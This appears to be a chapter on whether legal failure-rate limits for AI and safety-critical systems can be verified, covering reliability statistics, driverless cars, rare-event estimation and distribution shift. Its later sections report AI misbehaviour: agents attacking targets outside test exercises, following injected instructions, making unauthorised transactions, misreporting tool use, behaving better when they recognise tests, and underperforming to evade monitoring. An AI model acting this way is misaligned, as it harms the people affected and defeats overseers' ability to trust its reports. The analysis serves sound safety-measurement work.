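A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To establish an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) recalls that official requirements of this size prompted the original paper.

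Both papers ruled out showing such reliability by testing before release, but neither showed that achieving it is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990, and the evidence came from running many of them. Daniels and Tudor point out that even IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, accepts that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by such testing.

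Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system handles one input a day in use and a tester can run ten a second, the time needed to test for a rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour periods falls from over a million years to about 16 months. An AI triage tool is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because a hospital sees a limited number of patients a day, whereas a developer can run stored cases on many computers at once.

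Finding the right answer to each case then takes the most time. If a physician needs five minutes per case, the 3,000 cases needed for a limit of one in 1,000 take 250 hours. A limit of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 cases and 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. Physicians also make mistakes. If they mark even one case in 1,000 wrongly, the larger test set will contain about 300 wrong answers, while a system that fails once in 100,000 cases would fail only about three times.

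### How far driverless cars have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same statistics to cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The distance a driverless fleet needs depends heavily on which of these it counts:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
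|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The second row allows for failures during the test, and a fleet that is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of showing it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone, and suggested pilot schemes as a step between testing and general sale.

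The arithmetic hasn't changed, but a large improvement takes far less evidence to show than a small one. Companies now run large commercial fleets, and at least one has improved on human drivers by much more than 20%. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With 3 crashes, the upper bound is 7.8, so the true rate would be at least 87% lower than that of human drivers, if the company's estimate for human drivers is right.

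Even a large reduction in the death rate is hard to confirm. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the human rate would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The injury evidence also came from cars already carrying passengers on public roads, so it could not have informed the first decision to let the cars operate.

### Levy and Perl's method

Levy and Perl's braking example uses aviation's limit of one in a billion, so their test has to overcome the same problem. It relies on a tool called RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, developed for networks that classify images. Instead of waiting for failures, a tester measures how close the network comes to failing:

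1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and make perhaps 1,000 randomly disturbed copies.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence score that any wrong label receives.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong label would score above a chosen threshold, such as 60%.

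In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the wrong scores averaged 49.9% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The 60% threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so roughly 4% of disturbed copies would be confidently misclassified.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extend this from one image to a whole category, such as pedestrians, with a companion tool called *gRoMA*. They ran RoMA on 100 images per category and averaged the results. They then used Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far that average was likely to be from the true average for the category.

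Assuming that scores follow a bell curve lets a tester estimate the rate of failures that never occurred in the test, but this assumption is also the method's weak point. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the threshold is six standard deviations above the average. In a sample of 1,000 copies, the highest score is usually only a little over three standard deviations above the average. The estimate therefore depends on scores still following the curve in a range where the tester has no data.

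Suppose that one disturbed image in 100,000 triggers a different kind of error. A sample of 1,000 images would miss it 99% of the time, and the scores could still pass the check for normality even though the true failure rate was 10,000 times the limit. Levy and Perl accept that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that their method would then certify an unsafe system.

The scores often don't follow a bell curve. Levy and Katz found that, before rescaling, they did for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images. With rescaling, the tool returned a result for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. When it returns no result, Levy and Perl suggest redefining the test conditions until the scores fit a bell curve, and recording which conditions the certificate leaves out. The network could well behave least predictably in those omitted conditions. The alternative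 is to count every possible input, which is feasible only for small problems.

As evidence that RoMA is accurate, Levy and Perl cite *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared RoMA with an algorithm that calculates exactly what share of disturbed inputs a network gets wrong. On six small networks, RoMA was never more than one percentage point out. But those networks failed on between 11% and 95% of disturbed inputs, and an error of one percentage point is 10 million times a failure rate of one in a billion. The study also included five networks designed to prevent mid-air collisions, which were its closest examples to a real safety system. The exact algorithm had not finished on any of them after 24 hours, so RoMA's accuracy on them is unknown.

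Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the result for their own target. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, with scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it is

n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × margin²) = 4.6 ÷ (2 × 10^−18) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 images.

Counting failures directly needs ln(100) ÷ 10^−9, or about 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which is 500 million times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires. A computer that processed a million images a second would finish the direct test in under 80 minutes and the Hoeffding test in about 73,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials because it has to hold for any scores in the range, including ones that vary far more than the results of a system that almost never fails. Levy and Perl call the inequality "notoriously conservative"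 and warn that it could make developers abandon safe systems, but at this limit no developer could complete the Hoeffding test.

The gRoMA experiment had a much looser margin of 5 percentage points. Even so, with only 100 images, the basic inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the average overstated the network's reliability by more than this margin. Levy and colleagues reported a chance below 0.16% because they assumed the scores stay within five standard deviations of their average.

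The scores also leave out the images that a network gets wrong from the start. In the gRoMA experiment, these made up about 6% of ordinary test images, yet the scores ranged from 99.5% to 99.9%. The scores measure how stable correct answers are when something disturbs the image. RoMA seems a reasonable way to compare two networks or find a network's weakest category, but it can't establish that a braking system fails less than once in a billion hours.

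### Ways to need less testing

Simulation is the obvious way to accumulate billions of hours, but it works only if the simulator includes every situation that matters, with the right frequency. Suppose it leaves out something that happens once in 10 million hours, such as an overturned lorry lying across the road at night, and the car fails to stop one time in ten. The real failure rate from this cause alone is one in 100 million hours, which is ten times aviation's limit, however many hours the simulator has run without a failure.

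A developer can also test rare situations far more often than they occur, and weight the results by their real frequency. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once every 10,000 hours of driving. To keep collisions of this kind below one in 10 million hours, the car may fail in at most one case out of 1,000. Three thousand staged tests without a failure would show this, while testing on the road would take 30 million hours. But the conclusion depends on the estimate of 10,000 hours. If children run out once every 1,000 hours, the collision rate could be ten times the limit. The method also covers only the situations the developer has thought of.

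Splitting a failure into parts also reduces the testing needed. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 32,000, and do so independently, both will miss the same obstacle about once in a billion. Showing each rate takes 96,000 trials without a miss, compared with 3 billion for the pair. Butler and Finelli explain that this rarely helps with software, because proving that two programs fail independently would take about as much testing as proving the combined failure rate directly. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. They would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

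Engineers' existing knowledge of a system could replace some of the testing, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with test results. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that a system meets a limit of one failure per billion hours, but see a 10% chance of a flaw that causes a failure every 10,000 hours. After 50,000 hours without a failure, the probability of the flaw falls below one in 1,000. If the suspected flaw would cause a failure only once in 100 million hours, the same test leaves its probability at almost exactly 10%, although that failure rate is still ten times the limit. Testing can quickly rule out flaws that cause frequent failures, but confidence that there are none that cause rare failures has to come from the assessors' initial belief.

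Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify a strong enough belief. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. If a company's last ten products all met the target, an observer with no other information should still assume a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will miss it. They calculated that combining such a record with a long failure-free test improves confidence, but not dramatically.

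Near misses are appealing as evidence because they are much more common than the failures themselves. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply about one death for every 174 reported crashes. If driverless cars had the same ratio, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be about as informative as 275 million without a death. But the ratio may not hold for driverless cars, because a machine may fail differently from a person. A car that avoids nearly every scrape in a car park might still not recognise a stationary lorry at motorway speed, and its low crash rate would be misleading. RoMA also treats near misses as a guide to failures, using the runner-up's confidence score instead of a crash count.

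### Estimating rare answers from language models

Language models pose a further problem because they choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When the researchers took only the most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they collected 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them, nearly all of which a test with one answer per request would have missed.

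Collecting 10,000 answers per question is slow, so the researchers sampled from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrected for the alteration. If 1 in 5 of the copy's answers is harmful, and the copy is 2,000 times more likely than the original to give each of those answers, the original's failure rate is 1/5 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about that size from 500 answers.

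The correction works only if the copy makes every kind of mistake that the original makes. If one kind never appears in the sample, the estimate will be too low and the tester won't know it. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of one request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended this approach to probabilities of one in a billion. They tested it on two small language models, with more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish separately. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller model, 128 answers per estimate were typically enough to come within a factor of about 16 of the true rate in 95% of runs. (Creating the altered copy took extra computing, but for the rarest events in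 one group the whole process was still over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.)

This is the best evidence so far that a tester can measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate without billions of trials. But it covers only one fixed prompt at a time and an event that the tester can define exactly, such as the appearance of particular tokens. Dangerous medical advice is much harder to define. A factor of 16 is also a lot if the limit is strict. Both research teams needed access to the model's internal workings, so outside inspectors would need the developer's help to repeat such a test on a commercial model, though not to repeat Levy and Perl's.

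*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes predicting failures in everyday use by estimating the probability of a bad answer to each question in a test set, then using the highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set. The forecast is sound only if the highest probabilities follow the pattern predicted by extreme value theory, and if past questions are representative of future ones. The paper suggests updating forecasts with data from real use, which would make it easier to notice when either condition fails.

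### Which limits a regulator could verify

For limits that apply to single decisions, the cost of checking answers largely determines what is possible. For limits per hour, it is the size of the fleet:

| Limit | Use without a failure, at 95% confidence | Where the evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 decisions | 3,000 decisions | Tests before release |
| 1 in 100,000 decisions | 300,000 decisions | Tests before release if checking answers is cheap, otherwise monitored use |
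| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | Use by a large fleet |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | Decades of use by a large fleet, or assumptions about the design |

The EU's indicative figure for driverless vehicles, one death in 10 million hours, belongs in the third row. Ten thousand taxis working ten hours a day would need about ten months without a death to show that they meet it, and 1,500 taxis would need five and a half years. The authority has to approve them before any of this evidence exists. It could release them in stages and use Littlewood and Strigini's formula to decide how long each stage should be. Under that formula, a stage no longer than the period of failure-free operation so far has at least an even chance of passing without a failure. For a failure that kills people, a regulator would probably want better odds and therefore shorter stages.

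Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure the reliability of some software but probably not all of it, so standards are unlikely to demand a reliability figure. A developer who only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk. A regulator could avoid that by asking for a figure wherever engineers can measure one.

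Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day, so popular chatbots would go through 3 billion trials in a few days at most. But hardly anyone checks the answers, and a user who gets bad advice may never find out. If people noticed and reported only one failure in five, a record with no reported failures would support an upper bound five times as high as it would if they reported every failure. If nobody could recognise the failure, no amount of use would show that the rate was below the limit.

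Testing also can't directly show that the risk is low enough when a limit applies to a single event that affects a whole country. In the invented example of an attack on an electricity grid, the government accepted an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. To confirm that figure from experience, it would have to wait about 3,000 years without an attack. It can test some of the estimates behind the figure, such as how much of a simulated attack a model completes, but it has to rely on its intelligence agencies to judge the number of would-be attackers.

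## Whether a tested rate holds in real and open-ended use

A failure rate is an average over the cases in a test, so it changes when the mix of cases changes. Suppose an AI tool that reads chest X-rays gets 0.1% of common cases wrong and 5% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 1% of its work, its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%.

At a specialist hospital where rare cases make up 10% of the work, the rate is

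0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%.

That is about four times as high, although the tool reads each kind of X-ray exactly as well as before. Under a legal limit of 0.3%, the tool would pass at the first hospital and fail at the second.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and the inputs it receives in use. A change in the mix of cases is a mild form. A new hospital may also have different scanners, patients and record-keeping, which can raise the error rate on every kind of case.

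A widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse at a new hospital than its maker had reported. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, sold the model to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false.

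Epic had reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but in Michigan it scored 0.63. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins, rather than from different patients. Still, a hospital that bought the model because of Epic's figures would have expected a much better alarm. It could have discovered the shortfall by running the model on its own patients for a few months before showing staff any alerts.

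### Updates, users, attackers and shared faults

A failure rate can also change at a single site, for example when an update alters the system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often several versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT misbehaved in real conversations. GPT-5.1 brought a new failure, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had done a search. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that variation. If a law required new tests only for new models, regulators would miss changes in the rate while a model was in service.

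An update can improve one failure rate and worsen another. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report.

A measured failure rate applies to one version of a model in one configuration, including the safeguards around it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests when OpenAI had switched off its outer filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

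Users adapt too. Patients who learn that a triage tool moves anyone with chest pain to the front of the queue may start to mention it. Nurses who have seen the tool get 500 cases right may stop checking its work, and then more of its errors will reach patients even though its failure rate hasn't changed.

Attackers look for cases that a system gets wrong. Someone who wanted to fool the X-ray tool would send it only the rare images, and its failure rate would be 5% no matter how rarely those images appear in ordinary work. Levy and Perl leave attackers out of their certificate because their method follows aviation in treating failures as random accidents.

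Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests by Gray Swan, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model would read. With 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of such attacks, the attacks failed 99.79% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Even at that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

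Many copies of a system can also fail at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a triage tool that breaks down at each hospital on average one day in 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, about one hospital a day loses the tool and can send patients to a neighbour. If a shared fault causes them, all 1,000 hospitals lose the tool on the same day about once every three years. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator worried about simultaneous failures would need another rule, such as one requiring hospitals to install updates at different times.

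AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, might also spread failures to one another. OpenAI gave agents access to a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. If a model behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol, one malicious message could cause thousands of failures at once, and no test of a single agent would reveal this.

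### Keeping a bounded system within its limit

A stated operational domain gives the regulator some control over the mix of cases. If the X-ray tool has a limit of 0.3%, rare cases can make up no more than about 4% of its work, so the regulator could require a hospital to report when their share approaches that figure. The regulator could instead set separate limits for common and rare cases, which would remain valid whatever the mix. Either approach works only if someone has identified the rare cases. The 5% failure rate for rare cases is an average, and the tool may fail much more often on some kinds.

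A monitor can look for inputs outside the domain and pass them to a person. Suppose that 1% of the X-rays show children, whom the domain excludes, and that the tool misreads half of these. A monitor that recognises 90% of the children's X-rays leaves an extra failure rate of 0.05%, a third of the original 0.15%. If it also wrongly flags 2% of adult X-rays, then out of every 10,000 images it sends radiologists 90 children's X-rays and 198 adult X-rays that they didn't need to see. The monitor also can't help when the right answer changes but the inputs look the same. When researchers discover a drug interaction, for example, renewal requests look the same as before, but some have become dangerous to approve.

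Re-testing after updates catches changes in the system but requires many test cases. With a limit of one failure in 1,000 decisions, each new version needs about 3,000 test cases without a failure, so monthly updates would take 36,000 a year. A developer could reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same cases and asking physicians to review only those where the answers differ. But if the developer reuses the cases too often, it may tune the system to them.

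In-service reporting can pick up failures whose causes nobody anticipated, but it can be slow. Suppose a prescription tool makes 500 approvals a month and one in 1,000 is a failure, the highest rate the law allows. If an update made failures ten times as common, the regulator would probably notice within a month. If the update only doubled the failure rate, the regulator would need about a year and a half of reports to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the change from bad luck. With 50,000 approvals a month, detecting the doubling with the same probability would take less than a week. These times assume that somebody finds and reports every failure.

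The regulator also needs the power to suspend the system, and the people who depend on the system need an alternative. A hospital that has laid off its night nurses can't easily switch off its triage tool. If these conditions are met, a numerical limit seems workable for a system with a fixed task, as long as the law treats the measured rate as provisional.

### What to divide by

General-purpose assistants have no operational domain in this sense, so testers have no settled mix of cases to sample, and monitors can't check whether use has moved outside the domain. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as one use.

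*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that the lack of a count of AI use to compare with reported harms is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms from AI double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more of the failures, or companies may be using twice as much AI. Santoro regards driverless cars as the one area where the problem largely doesn't arise, because regulators can get counts of both crashes and miles driven.

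Take an imaginary health assistant that makes 100 harmful errors in a month, each affecting a different person:

| Denominator | Number in the month | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (single replies) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conversations | 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Tasks (health problems people wanted to resolve) | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| People who used it | 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Cases treated (people who changed their treatment because of it) | 2,000 | 1 in 20 |

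All five rates describe the same harm. The company would presumably advertise the first. It could halve that rate without helping anyone by making the assistant ask twice as many short questions before giving advice. The number of people is harder to inflate, but using it gives someone who asks one question the same weight as someone who asks fifty. The rate in the last row is closest to what worries a doctor, and it is the hardest to measure because the company rarely learns what people did next.

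Hospitals keep far better records of what happens to people than chatbot companies do, but Santoro finds no easy way to calculate a rate of harm there either. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of AI outputs, many of which no clinician sees. Counting the decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation would better reflect patient care, but most electronic records don't mark those decisions. Counting every patient visit in which some AI was running would be easier, but it would give a scheduling aid the same weight as a tool that diagnoses cancer. None of these rates would show that the AI had caused the harm, which would require a comparison with similar patients treated without it.

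Chatbot developers already have some counts of failures in real use, so part of the problem is disclosure. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and calculated failures per 100,000 model replies. A regulator could require such figures. They would be harder to get for hiring. Santoro notes that nearly all of America's largest companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI influences, because employers don't have to disclose them and vendors don't report them.

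### Disputed failures and long tasks

People disagree about what counts as a failure in much of what assistants do. Suppose someone asks how to stop taking an antidepressant. One psychiatrist might want the assistant to explain how to reduce the dose gradually, while another might consider any answer except "see your doctor" a failure. A regulator could pick one of these views, but the failure rate would then partly measure how often the assistant agreed with the regulator.

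Whether a model meets a numerical target can depend on how the test is marked. OpenAI adjusts scores on its health tests for length because longer answers have more chances to earn points. On one of these tests, HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 before the adjustment. After it, GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. If the law required a score of at least 57, only GPT-5.5 would be legal based on the unadjusted scores, and only GPT-5.6 Sol based on the adjusted ones.

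An AI agent's failure rate may depend on how clearly its instructions are written. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. A developer could argue that the 60 attacks broke no stated rule, but most people would probably answer that an agent shouldn't need to be told not to attack strangers. Whichever view a regulator took, the rate changed thirtyfold with one change to the instructions.

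Agents also take many steps, and errors accumulate. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%.

The agent could make no more than about one error in 100,000 steps to have a 99% chance of finishing without an error. A per-step limit that looks strict can therefore still allow most long tasks to fail.

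The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent corrects its own mistakes. Correcting nine out of ten would raise the chance of finishing with no uncorrected error from 37% to about 90%. Errors may also cluster, since an agent that misunderstands the request at the start may get every later step wrong, while one that understands it may finish without error. Regulators would therefore do better to measure failure rates on whole tasks than to calculate them from step-by-step rates.

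### Forecasting failures from real conversations

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had a new, unreleased model write another. They used an AI grader to check the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After the model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the results.

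The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a type of prohibited content had changed by at least half since the previous model, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. This makes the method more useful than the usual test to a developer deciding what to fix before release.

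The errors are still large for a regulator with a fixed limit. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Under a limit of 10, the model would have passed before release and then reached more than three times the permitted rate. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the test software and the real service, some of which they have since fixed. They estimate that a perfect copy of the service would have kept the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. For GPT-5.4, however, their method worked about as well overall as assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

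The forecasts also apply only to part of ChatGPT's use, because the researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. New features or world events can change what people ask, and very rare failures are unlikely to appear in the sample.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method without OpenAI's private data. With WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 with recent private data. An independent auditor could use this version to spot a failure rate that is ten times too high, but not one that is slightly over the limit.

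### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.1% of the transcripts that the forecasting method produced from real conversations as tests, so the method removes most of these clues for ordinary chat.

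Later models have shown more awareness of being tested in the reasoning they write before answering. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of this awareness in 50.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future versions always to be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course.

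A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, though it need not. The clearest evidence that this can happen is a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which gave models a task with an improper shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version (57% without it, 53% with it). The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. If the effect is general, tests that models recognise will make them look safer than they are.

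The 12% could instead overstate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack outside targets in real use. The model often considered whether the UK institute's hacking exercises were simulated, and it may have attacked those targets because it thought they weren't real. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated before overstepping their instructions. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks its targets are simulated is still dangerous if it mistakes a real company's network for a simulated one.

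OpenAI reran about 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks and found 53% fewer serious violations with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was 57% when it left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, so test awareness seemed to matter little to the comparison. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Developers seldom publish how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic reported that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, a regulator can't correct a tested failure rate with a margin, because it doesn't know how large to make it or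 whether to raise or lower the rate.

### Limits for each use or kind of failure

Supporters of numerical limits can accept most of this and still argue that a regulator can regulate each use of a general-purpose model instead of setting a single failure rate for the model. If a hospital uses a chatbot to sort patients by urgency, the hospital and its supplier have created a system with a known task, a countable set of patients and someone to check the answers. The limit would apply to that service, and other uses of the same model, such as writing poems, could have no limit.

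A regulator could also set limits for particular kinds of serious failure wherever they occur. OpenAI already measures several kinds separately. In one set of tests, agents worked in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a policy that told the agent when to ask for the user's approval:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
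|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The separate figures are still more useful than an overall rate, because they show that the policy made GPT-6 Astra less likely to spend money without permission but did nothing to stop leaks. A regulator could set a stricter limit for whichever failure does more harm, without having to decide what counts as good advice on every subject.

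Each limit should apply to failures as a share of the occasions on which that failure could happen. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a threat of suicide and a chatbot misses one threat in ten. Its failure rate is a reassuring 1 in 10,000 across all conversations, but 10% across those that contain a threat.

A limit for agents might cover acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. OpenAI flagged acts at least that severe in 34 of the 54,218 coding tasks it reran with GPT-6 Astra, or about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, a company that gave the model 1,000 similar tasks a day would see about three such acts in a five-day week. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks may not resemble those of its customers, so a regulator would want the same count from real use, checked by someone outside OpenAI.

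Both kinds of limit leave important gaps. Regulating by use doesn't cover someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain. No hospital chose that use, and the company's terms may say the chatbot isn't for medical advice. A regulator could treat a use as declared once it makes up a certain share of conversations, which the company can estimate from its own records. Rarer uses would still have no limit, even dangerous ones.

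Limits on known kinds of failure don't cover new ones. Before GPT-5.1, nobody would have written a limit for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and a fairly common kind of failure. An agent's work can also cross several regulated uses. If a job used ten services that each failed independently once in 1,000 times, about one job in 100 would go wrong even though every service met its own limit.

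Graders may also miss failures that a model conceals. Williams and colleagues rely on the model's written reasoning to identify several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. OpenAI reports that this reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models, and that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The number of recorded failures could therefore fall after an update because the model had become better at hiding them, and a regulator would have to find out whether this had happened before treating the new version as safer.

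## How legal numbers change conduct, and who should choose them

A company that has to meet or report a number can make its product safer, or it can find a way to produce a better number without making the product safer. Official investigations describe the second response at NASA, whose managers relied on optimistic estimates for the Space Shuttle; at Boeing, which made wrong assumptions about 737 MAX pilots; and at Volkswagen, which designed its diesel cars to pass the emissions test.

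### The Space Shuttle's 1 in 100,000

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

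The managers had evidence against their figure. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100, but each Shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubled the chance of a failure. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

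No law set a maximum failure rate for the Shuttle. Jones, a NASA engineer, writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA needed to estimate the rate because it planned to launch a spacecraft containing plutonium. The boosters' record suggested about one failure in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that nothing quantitative justified the change. Jones traces this practice to the Apollo programme, when an analysis gave a moon landing less than a 5% chance of success. The head of NASA stopped such work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm".

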